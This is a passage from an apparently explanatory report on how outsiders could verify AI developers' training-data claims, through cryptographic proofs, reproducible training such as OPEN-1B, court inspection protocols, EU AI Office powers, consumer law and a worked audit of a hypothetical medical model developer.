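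The equations use whole numbers, which can be added in any order without changing the result. But developers have to convert the model to whole-number arithmetic first, so a proof covers a run done that way, not an ordinary floating-point run on the same data.

*zkDL* (2023), an early system for proving neural network training, handled 10 million parameters. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) introduced Kaizen, which produces a proof after each training step, however long the training lasts. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reached 13 billion parameters by proving only LoRA fine-tuning, which freezes the original model and trains a small add-on. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) ties a similar proof to a manifest of data sources, preprocessing and licences. The most recent system, *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), proves how well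 the finished model does on texts that an auditor picks, rather than proving the training itself.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, collected figures in November 2026 on the resources that several such systems use. They warn against comparing the figures closely, because the systems ran on different hardware and prove different things.

| System | What the developer proves | Largest model | Time to make the proof |
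|---|---|---|---|
| *zkDL* | One training step | 10 million parameters | Less than a second |
| Kaizen | One training step | A simplified image model with 10 million parameters | About 15 minutes |
| zkLoRA | One LoRA fine-tuning step | 13 billion parameters | 2 to 4 minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One LoRA fine-tuning step | Not given | 17 to 31 seconds |
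| zkLLMPoT | The finished model's score on chosen texts | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for the main operations |

In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, a laptop checked the final proof for a whole run in under a fifth of a second. But the developer must first generate the proof, which with zkLoRA takes roughly a thousand times as long as the fine-tuning step itself. At that rate, the medical model's 10,000 chip-hours of training would become 10 million, and the rental bill would rise from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Proving a run that trained a model from scratch would probably be even more expensive, because such training changes every weight. Liang and colleagues call a full proof "prohibitively expensive at Transformer scale", referring to the design behind today's language models.

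*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes a method in which a trusted auditor repeats the training while controlling hardware differences. It took 6 seconds per step on a test similar to one where Kaizen needed about 15 minutes, but the auditor has to see the data.

If proofs come to require less computation, auditors could ask much better questions. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer commits to the dataset and weights and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can then ask questions, which the developer answers with further proofs. A writer could ask whether the committed dataset contains her novel and get a reliable answer without seeing the rest of the data. zkLLMPoT can't do this because its proof leaves out the training data. It could still help with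 closed models by proving that the error score in a membership test came from the model being tested.

### Secure hardware

A developer can get a much cheaper guarantee from a tamper-resistant chip, but only if everyone trusts the chip's maker. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes a demonstration by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, and Mithril Security, a start-up that sells secure computing. The demonstration relies on a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip already in most servers.

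When the server starts, the module records hashes of the server's basic software so any tampering can be detected. It then ties the hashes of the training code and data to the hash of the finished weights, and issues a certificate that outsiders can check. Anyone who has the data can confirm that it matches the hash in the certificate. The training runs on ordinary GPUs, which avoids a thousandfold slowdown.

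The demonstration covered only fine-tuning on public data in Microsoft's cloud, and no third party had audited the system or tested how well it resists attack. A certificate for fine-tuning also doesn't cover the data used to train the original model, which is usually most of the training data. Xia and colleagues agree that secure hardware is fast, but point out that users have to trust both the vendor and how it built the secure area.

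### OPEN-1B

In September 2026, the company Gensyn released OPEN-1B, a model whose training anyone can repeat exactly. It has 1.61 billion parameters and was trained on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps. Gensyn published the full dataset, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a program for replaying the training. According to the paper *OPEN-1B*, an auditor can run any step on a consumer graphics card, a Mac or an ordinary processor and get the same weights as Gensyn, down to the last bit.

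Gensyn achieved this with a library called RepOps, which does every sum in the same order on every type of chip. Where chips behave differently, it generally matches the least capable one. For example, Apple's GPUs turn extremely small numbers into zero, so RepOps does the same on every chip. It calculates each random number directly from the seed and the number's position, so the result doesn't depend on how many chips share the work.

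The order in which a training program reads documents also had to be made reproducible, because it usually changes with the number of machines. Gensyn defined a single stream. Starting from one seed, the software picks a source for each document, shuffles the files within each source and the documents within each file, joins everything into one long sequence, and cuts it into pieces of about 4,000 tokens. A laptop working through a step alone gets the same pieces in the same order as the 48 GPUs that did the original training.

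At each step, Gensyn also recorded a hash covering the batch of data, the weights, the gradients and the training software's other running values. To check a step, an auditor

1. loads the last checkpoint before it
2. regenerates the batch from the seed and the public dataset
3. does one after another the calculations that the 48 GPUs did in parallel
4. hashes the result and compares it with the published hash.

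The developer can't blame a mismatch on rounding. Gensyn did some of this checking itself when technical problems forced it to restart from earlier checkpoints, using the hashes of the repeated steps to confirm that each restart had gone correctly. The seed also determines the starting weights, so an auditor can rule out that Gensyn began with a model already trained on something else.

The dataset combines four public collections:

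| Source | Content | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline | Web pages | 300.5 billion | 66.7% |
| FineWeb-Edu | Educational web pages | 59.8 billion | 13.3% |
| The Stack v2 | Computer code | 54.2 billion | 12.0% |
| Proof-Pile-2 | Science and mathematics | 36.0 billion | 8.0% |

The listed data adds up to about 450 billion tokens, but the run ended at 400 billion, so the list is only 89% accurate by volume, even though Gensyn hid nothing. Anyone can regenerate the data stream to find out which documents the run didn't reach.

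All this made training about five times slower than with standard software on the same 48 GPUs, and almost seven times slower on a single machine with eight GPUs. These figures exclude hashing, which took about 6 seconds per step when a typical step lasted 28. With hashing included, training on the 48 GPUs was also nearly seven times slower. Gensyn had saved time by doing much of the arithmetic in 8-bit integers. With the more usual 16-bit numbers, its software was 12 times slower than the standard software on one machine.

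Partly because of the cost, Gensyn trained on a tenth as much text as Ai2 used for OLMo 2 1B, and its model does worse on most benchmarks. On a standard set of ten tasks, it averages 50.1, compared with 61.5 for OLMo 2 1B. The release also covers only the first, longest stage of training, so an assistant built on OPEN-1B would need its own record of the later stages. That may be feasible even for reinforcement learning, since *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* reports that engineers working on SGLang, a program for running language models, have helped make that kind of training fully reproducible.

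All nine people who wrote *OPEN-1B* work for Gensyn, which owns RepOps and would benefit if customers or regulators began to demand this kind of training. Readers can check the central claim by replaying steps. They can't as easily check whether the speed comparisons were chosen to look good, although the paper does report unflattering ones.

### How many steps to replay

Suppose a developer used undeclared data in k of the 80,957 steps, and an auditor replays 810 steps chosen at random, or 1% of the run. The chance of finding at least one of the k is about

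1 − (1 − 810/80,957)^k

| Steps with undeclared data | Chance of finding one by replaying 1% of the run | Chance by replaying 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A single mismatch disproves the claim that the declared data explains the whole run, but finding no mismatches in a partial replay is much weaker evidence that the claim is true. If the auditor replays 810 steps and they all match, the developer could easily have used undeclared data in ten steps the auditor didn't replay. For most of the run, each step contained 4.7 million tokens, enough for 36 novels of 130,000 tokens each.

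The auditor's work is also harder than the table suggests. Gensyn published a checkpoint only for every 100 steps, so an auditor who wants to check step 4,250 has to start from step 4,200 and replay the 50 steps in between. Checking 810 steps scattered at random would mean replaying about 30,000, over a third of the run. Replaying eight complete blocks of 100 steps takes much less compute. If the undeclared data went into 100 steps in 100 different blocks, this has about a 65% chance of finding some of it. But if all 100 steps fall in the same block, the chance drops to 1%, so a developer who knew that auditors replayed whole blocks would put all the undeclared data in one.

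Auditors could also replay the whole run instead of sampling it. Based on the speed Gensyn measured on eight Nvidia H100 chips, one H100 would need about 15 minutes for a typical step and 2.4 years for the whole run. A hundred volunteers with one chip each could finish in about nine days, because the checkpoints let them all start at different places. Gensyn proposes this kind of shared audit, in which many people each certify some of the steps. If at least one honest person replayed each block and every hash matched, outsiders would know that the list of data for that run was complete, which no test on a finished model can establish.

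The cost of replaying a training run grows quickly with model size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* concludes that it makes little sense to demand full reproducibility from developers of trillion-parameter models at 2026 prices. It suggests starting with small models and accepting checks on samples of the training. It also proposes public services that would rerun training and publish the hashes, as Debian's test servers do for software.

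### Whether OPEN-1B meets the code clause

OPEN-1B easily satisfies the OSAID's Data Information requirement, since Gensyn released the data itself. It is less clear that the code complies. The OSAID requires the complete source code used for training, under an OSI-approved licence. *OPEN-1B* promises the full codebase for training the model, but it also calls RepOps "a proprietary library".

OPEN-1B probably doesn't qualify as open source AI unless Gensyn publishes the RepOps source code under an approved licence. Gensyn could argue that RepOps is only a tool, like a compiler. Many developers train with Nvidia's closed mathematical libraries, and nobody expects them to publish those. But the OSI exempts compilers because they are standard tools, whereas only Gensyn makes RepOps and the whole release depends on it. A model can also meet the definition in full even if nobody can replay its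 training.

A closed library is also a problem for the audit. If RepOps contained a hidden instruction that altered the weights at certain steps, it would alter them in the replay too, so the hashes would still match. Auditors could rule this out if they could read the source code. Otherwise, another team could write its own library from the rules Gensyn has described, such as the order of each sum, and check whether it produces the same hashes.

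### Replay needs the data

Gensyn could publish everything because it used only public collections. The OSAID lets developers keep some data private, and missing data is a much bigger problem for a replay than for a description. As *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* points out, a substantially equivalent dataset won't give identical weights, so Data Information isn't enough for a replay.

A small private source can block the entire audit. The medical company's hospital notes make up 5 billion of its 350 billion tokens, or 1.4%. If the company mixed its sources as Gensyn did, each step of 4.7 million tokens would contain about 67,000 tokens of notes, and outsiders without the notes couldn't replay any step. The company could avoid this by training on the encyclopedia and the web crawl first and leaving the journals and notes until the end. Outsiders could then check the first 87% of the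 run, but a dishonest company would hide its pirated textbooks in the last 13%. The change of order might also make the model worse.

The company would have to let someone else's computers process the private part of the data. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that the developer first give the verifier only hashes of its training records. A computing cluster that both sides trust then receives the records, confirms that they match the hashes and runs the checks, so the verifier never sees the raw data. The OSAID doesn't require developers to take part in such a process or to keep the records needed for it.

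### Replay can't show where the data came from

A successful replay proves that certain text produced certain weights. Pirated copies of the medical company's journal articles would pass as easily as purchased ones, because identical files give identical hashes. Paraphrased hospital notes would also pass, and the auditor wouldn't learn whose notes they came from or whether the patients had agreed.

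The data can be connected to its source only if the source takes part. A thesis from Delft University of Technology, *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, shows how this might work for a bank's records. Before training starts, the bank publishes a commitment to the records it has authorised for use. The developer commits to its training data. It later proves that it carried out the training correctly, and how far its data overlaps with the authorised records, without the auditor seeing either set.

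The three hospitals could do the same with their notes, which would make it hard for the company to claim that a data broker's records came from them. So far the method works only for linear and logistic regression, which are far simpler than a language model. It also relies on the hospitals to authorise only the notes of patients who consented. It would help less with the journals, because a publisher's commitment would match a pirated copy of an article as well as a paid one.

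## Who could inspect the data, and what a full audit needs

An auditor would need the hospital notes and the journal archive to replay the medical company's whole training run, but the OSAID lets the company withhold both. Someone would have to examine them in confidence. US judges have approved rules that let copyright plaintiffs examine large developers' data this way. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Office has also been able to demand records without a lawsuit.

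### Inspection in copyright cases

In a US lawsuit, each side must give the other relevant evidence before trial, in a stage called discovery. The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023 for training models on its articles. The two sides negotiated rules for inspecting Microsoft's data, and a judge in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York approved them in *Stipulation and Order re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025).

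Microsoft puts the data on a laptop that is disconnected from other devices and kept in a secure room. The newspapers' lawyers and experts sign a non-disclosure agreement, show photo identification and leave their phones and cameras outside. They can search the data with their own software if Microsoft approves it, and automated searches can run day and night. They may note file names and statistics, such as the number of matches, but not the text itself. If they want an extract for a court filing, Microsoft has seven business days to supply it or object, and the judge can settle any remaining dispute.

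An auditor could adopt most of these rules. Searching the full text is especially valuable because it can find one obscure article that a test on the finished model would almost certainly miss. But the protocol covers only data for post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. Microsoft says it took no part in the earlier stages, and the newspapers reserved the right to challenge that. Microsoft also chooses which files to load. The protocol has no step for comparing those files with hashes or a log of the training run, so inspectors can learn what the files contain but not whether the model was also trained on other files.

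Futurism describes a similar arrangement for OpenAI's data. Lawyers for Sarah Silverman and other authors could view it on a locked-down computer at the company's San Francisco headquarters, the first time OpenAI had let outsiders see it.

The public learns little from these inspections directly. Microsoft's data is for "attorneys' eyes only", and the same court's *Stipulated order regarding protective order in NYT and newspapers cases* (2025) added a further category, "Outside Counsel Only". But in July 2025 the judge refused to seal parts of filings that OpenAI said contained proprietary information about its technology, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can't Shield 'Sensitive' Files From Public Eye in IP Suit* (2025).

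Court rulings have also named sources that developers' own documents left out. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found in June 2025 that Anthropic had downloaded more than 7 million pirated books. Nearly 200,000 came from Books3, at least 5 million from the pirate site Library Genesis and at least 2 million from another, Pirate Library Mirror. Anthropic's public description of the data for its Claude 3 models mentioned "publicly available information on the Internet" and data from third parties, but no pirate library. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided the same week, Judge Vince Chhabria wrote that Meta had downloaded books from Library Genesis and Anna's Archive after exploring licences with publishers. Meta had said publicly that all of Llama 3's data came from "publicly available sources". Anyone can download from a pirate site, so that phrase can be literally true without disclosing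 that the books were pirated.

Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. He added that buying a copy later would not excuse the earlier theft, though it might reduce the damages. The medical company would face the same problem if it pirated the journal articles and bought a licence after training. An auditor would therefore need the date the company first obtained each file, as well as proof that it eventually paid.

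Possessing a pirated book also doesn't prove that a particular model was trained on it. Anthropic kept a central library and drew different training sets from it, so an auditor would need to know which files went into each training run.

### Deleted records

Training data can be deleted before anyone inspects it. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 identified two collections, totaling 67 billion tokens, only as Books1 and Books2. Letters unsealed in a lawsuit that book authors brought against OpenAI later showed that the company had deleted both in 2022. OpenAI said it had stopped using them, and the plaintiffs sought its internal messages about the deletion.

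A better-known dispute concerns ChatGPT's output logs, the records of what it wrote to users, which the newspapers wanted to search for copied articles. After they complained that OpenAI was deleting logs, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang's May 2025 order, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, required the company to preserve them. The parties agreed to end the continuing duty that October, in the court's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). In March 2026 Wang told OpenAI to produce 88 million logs and put off deciding whether to punish it, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The logs don't record what the model was trained on, though they can show that it repeated an article.

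US courts expect companies to keep evidence once they can foresee a lawsuit. The OSAID has no such requirement, so the medical company could delete its download records the day after release and keep the open-source label. In the *Bartz* settlement, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion and destroy its pirated files, subject to any legal duty to preserve them. Destroying the files protects the authors but makes a later audit harder.

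Court inspection also needs a plaintiff with a legal claim and enough money to pursue it. OpenAI's own account of the case, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, lists new motions and orders in September and October 2026, almost three years after the suit began. The plaintiff's lawyers are looking for their own client's work, so they have little reason to check the rest of a developer's disclosure.

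### The EU's AI Office

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. Under *Article 91* in the European Commission's edition of the AI Act, the Commission can demand a provider's documentation and "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance. *Article 92* allows it to evaluate a model, appoint independent experts and request access, including to source code. It can then order changes or remove a model from the market, as Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

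Each demand under Article 91 must warn the provider about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Refusing to answer can itself bring a fine, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A developer that lies to the AI Office therefore risks a fine that it wouldn't risk by publishing false Data Information.

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after these powers took effect. Each was titled "Simple request for information" (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

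The Commission asked companies about security and, on training data, about how they comply with EU copyright rules. Technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said it had contacted developers that hadn't published the required training-data form or hadn't answered informal questions about copyright, according to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She promised to take every step needed to make companies comply, Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported. But asking developers for missing forms only addresses whether a disclosure exists.

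The Act discourages a deeper check. Recital 108, which guides interpretation of the law, says the Office should monitor the summaries without a "work-by-work assessment" of the training data for copyright compliance. The Office could still ask for a table of token counts by source and compare it with a provider's summary, since that wouldn't involve deciding whether the provider had infringed copyright. A provider that didn't want to share the table would probably cite the recital anyway.

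The Office's power to inspect is also limited. According to the law firm Orrick (2024), the Act gives the Commission no direct power to interview people or inspect premises, except when it acts as a market surveillance authority, a body that checks products already on sale. Otherwise it depends largely on what providers send.

Checking those answers requires staff. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports 71 staff in two units, one for regulation and compliance and one for the risks of the most advanced models, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the evaluation unit alone at 36. Christoph cites a recommendation of at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. All of these staff have many duties besides checking training data.

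Insiders could help, and the Office has opened a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for businesses that build on someone else's model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Shen and colleagues expect regulators to depend on complaints for facts such as consent and licensing. For example, an engineer who saw the medical company download pirated journals could quickly report it.

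But the medical model would probably fall outside these rules. Its training took about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations, below the rough threshold of 10²³ that the Commission's guidelines use for a general-purpose model. If the company sold the model as part of a high-risk medical device, national authorities could demand full access to the training data where their work required it. Politis reports that the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems in regulated products until 2 August 2028.

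### Whether consumer law covers a false label

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims and compel a company to produce documents. It also expects businesses to have evidence for factual claims before advertising them. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, a photo-storage company that it accused of misleading users about face recognition and about deleting their photos. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the models it had built from those photos. Consumer law can therefore apply to false statements about the data behind a model.

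In 2022 a US appeals court upheld an order against companies that had falsely advertised a version of Neo4j's database as free and open source, after removing a restriction from its licence without permission. Neo4j, a competitor, had sued under the Lanham Act, which covers false advertising. The judges could compare the advertisements with a licence that anyone could read, so Neo4j didn't need to find out where hidden data came from.

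A false "open source AI" label would be harder to challenge because the developer could point to the continuing dispute over the term and argue that customers don't expect it to mean compliance with the OSAID. A more specific statement, such as "this model meets OSAID 1.0" or "every patient consented", would give a regulator a definite claim to disprove. The medical company would be in a weak position if it had used such statements to sell its model to hospitals.

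Private lawsuits offer less. Shen and colleagues explain that someone suing under California's Unfair Competition Law must have lost money and can obtain only a court order or restitution. A copyright owner would have to show harm from the missing or false disclosure, separate from any harm caused by the training. Competitors can sue under the Lanham Act, but they may not win. In 2014 the Supreme Court allowed the juice maker POM Wonderful to sue Coca-Cola over a drink label, but a jury later sided with Coca-Cola.

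European law is more helpful on evidence because courts and authorities can require an advertiser to prove a factual claim, and can treat the claim as false if the proof is missing or inadequate. One directive covers claims to consumers and another covers claims to businesses, so hospitals could benefit. A developer might reply that its Data Information is technical documentation rather than advertising.

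The OSI can publicly object to a label, but it can't demand a contract, enter a data room or fine a developer for lying.

### A full audit of the medical company

The parts of an audit given at the start of this report can form an eight-step procedure. The table shows how far the OSAID supports each step.

| Step | What Data Information supplies | What the released code supplies | What needs a new duty |
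|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the claims in writing | Most of the claims about sources and how the developer obtained them | The processing the developer says it did | Naming the exact model version and stages of training |
| 2. Commit to manifests by hash before release | A list of sources | Filters to regenerate the list of web pages | Publishing the hashes and keeping the files |
| 3. Keep the records | A description of acquisition | The filtering code | Keeping download logs, contracts and consent forms |
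| 4. Give an independent auditor access | Nothing | A chance to prepare tools in advance | A right to see the data and question staff |
| 5. Trace sampled records to their source | The names of suppliers to ask, if the description is detailed | How the company altered each record | A link from each record to its original |
| 6. Reconcile token counts | Nothing compulsory | The tokenizer, for recounting | Counts for each source and a training log |
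| 7. Test for undeclared data | The declared sources to compare with | The means to run tests, along with the published weights | Access to all the data for searching |
| 8. Publish a verdict | The statements to judge | Nothing | Publishing bad results as well as good ones |

Suppose the company has told the two lies described earlier. It pirated the 5 million journal articles, then bought a licence after training. It also bought the hospital notes from a broker but says that three hospitals supplied the notes and that the patients consented.

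The first claim might read: "All journal articles used in any stage of training Version 1.0 came only from the publisher, under a licence in force when training began." Because the claim specifies when the licence had to be in force, the company can't satisfy it with a later invoice.

Next, the company lists every document in a manifest, a machine-readable inventory, and publishes a hash of the manifest before releasing the model so that any later change to the list can be detected. The company can add a secret random value to each hospital note before hashing it, and give those values only to the auditor, so that outsiders can't use the hashes to confirm guesses about the notes.

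The manifest won't show how the company made its choices. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) argues that transparency rules don't reveal the practices, standards and rationales behind AI systems. The auditor would therefore want internal messages about why the company chose a source, along with the download records, which in this case include a log showing a pirate site's address.

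The company might have forged its log, so the auditor also needs records that other people keep. Financial auditors trace entries in the accounts back to receipts to see whether the entries are real, and they check outside records against the accounts to find what the company left out. The data auditor can do the same by comparing the manifests with the company's bank statements and cloud-storage bills. If the company paid a data broker but no manifest lists one, the auditor would have evidence that the company left out a data source.

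For the journals, where the pirated and licensed texts are the same, the auditor has to compare the date when each file first appeared in the company's storage with the date when the publisher delivered it. Checking 300 articles at random would be enough to catch piracy on this scale. If only 1% had come from another source, the chance of missing all of them would be

(1 − 0.01)³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

If all 300 sampled articles pass, the auditor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the articles came from elsewhere, which could still be almost 50,000 articles. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks. Sampling the listed articles cannot reveal a collection missing from the list.

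To check the notes, the auditor writes directly to the three hospitals and asks whether each sampled note is theirs and whether they gave it to the company. The auditor needs to ask both questions because the broker might have obtained genuine notes from the same hospitals without permission.

The auditor can also compare token counts. Suppose the manifests add up to 350 billion tokens, but the log records 75,000 steps of 4.8 million tokens, or 360 billion. The company might explain the extra 10 billion by saying it trained on the 5-billion-token encyclopedia three times. The auditor can confirm this if the log identifies the documents in each step. Matching totals alone wouldn't prove much, since the company could have replaced 350 million tokens of web pages with the same amount of pirated textbooks. To rule that out, the auditor would need a hash for each step and a full replay of the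 training.

The auditor then searches all the declared data for known pirate collections and tests whether the model can reproduce texts that the search didn't find. If the model reproduces a long textbook passage that isn't in the declared data, either the declared data is incomplete or the developer started from another model's weights.

A published verdict could look like this:

| Claim | Verdict | Evidence | Exclusion or missing record |
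|---|---|---|---|
| The articles came from the publisher under a licence in force at training | Contradicted | Download log; licence dated after training | Whether training on them was lawful |
| Three hospitals supplied the notes with consent | Contradicted | The hospitals supplied none of 300 sampled notes; payment to a broker | What patients had told the broker |
| The web pages came from three named Common Crawl snapshots | Supported | The auditor reran the filters and all 400 million page hashes matched | Whether website owners had given permission |
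| No other text went into the model | Undecidable | Token totals matched | Hashes for each training step |

The company would fail on the two claims that matter most to patients and publishers. An auditor with only the Data Information and the released code could have checked the claim about web pages, if the company published its page hashes, but would have had to leave the other three claims undecided.

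### What financial auditors can rely on

Like Data Information, published accounts are a company's own description of itself, but laws and institutions govern how they are prepared and checked. Accounting standards specify what counts as income and when to record it, whereas data auditors have no agreed rule yet on whether to count sources, pages or tokens. In Britain, the Companies Act 2006 gives auditors access to a company's books at all times and lets them demand explanations from its staff. Knowingly or recklessly misleading an auditor is a crime. In the United States, chief executives of listed companies must personally certify the accounts and can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. A public board also inspects the firms that audit these companies.

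These protections sometimes fail. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after €1.9 billion that it claimed to hold in Asian bank accounts turned out not to exist. The *Financial Times* reported that its auditor, EY, had for years failed to confirm the money directly with a bank in Singapore. An auditor of training data could easily make the same mistake and approve forged hospital letters by accepting them from the medical company without contacting the hospitals.

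Financial auditors also tolerate errors too small to influence someone relying on the accounts, and an error of 0.1% in sales is rarely large enough to matter. But 0.1% of the medical company's training text is 350 million tokens, or about 2,700 novels. Damages for pirating that many could reach about $400 million at the US maximum of $150,000 per work. For a claim that a developer used "no pirated books", the auditor would have to choose a much lower threshold or report that the claim can't be confirmed.

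### Cost, secrecy and small developers

A full audit could cost more than the computing for a small model. If two people each spent 30 working days auditing the medical company at $1,500 a day, the bill would be $90,000, while renting the chips would cost tens of thousands of dollars. For a large developer, $90,000 would be a small expense, but its audit would take much longer.

Most of the expense comes from private data. A small developer that trains only on public datasets can release copies and hashes and let outsiders do much of the checking. For the medical company, auditors could concentrate their confidential work on the 13% of tokens from private sources. Keeping records during training is much cheaper than reconstructing them later. It seems fair to expect even a small company to keep its contracts and download logs, especially if it wants hospitals to rely on its account of patient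 consent.

Developers worry that auditors will leak their methods. An expert who learns how one company filters its data might work for a competitor next year. The New York Times protocol shows that even opponents in a lawsuit can agree on workable limits, and an audit could also temporarily bar auditors from working for competitors. The objection has less force for anyone who claims the OSAID label, since the definition has no exception for trade secrets. Patient privacy is a better reason for caution. The auditor would need a lawful basis for reading hospital notes, and having each hospital's own staff check the sample might be safer.

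Small developers could also share the burden through random selection, with everyone keeping records but only a few undergoing a full audit each year. For this to deter lying, the penalty has to make up for the low chance of being caught. If a company saves $2 million by pirating journals and has a 5% chance of an audit that would certainly expose it, the penalty must exceed

$2 million ÷ 0.05 = $40 million

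At worst, the OSI could publicly declare that the company's model isn't open source. That might ruin a developer whose customers insist on the label, but a company that sells mainly to hospitals that don't require it could ignore the declaration.
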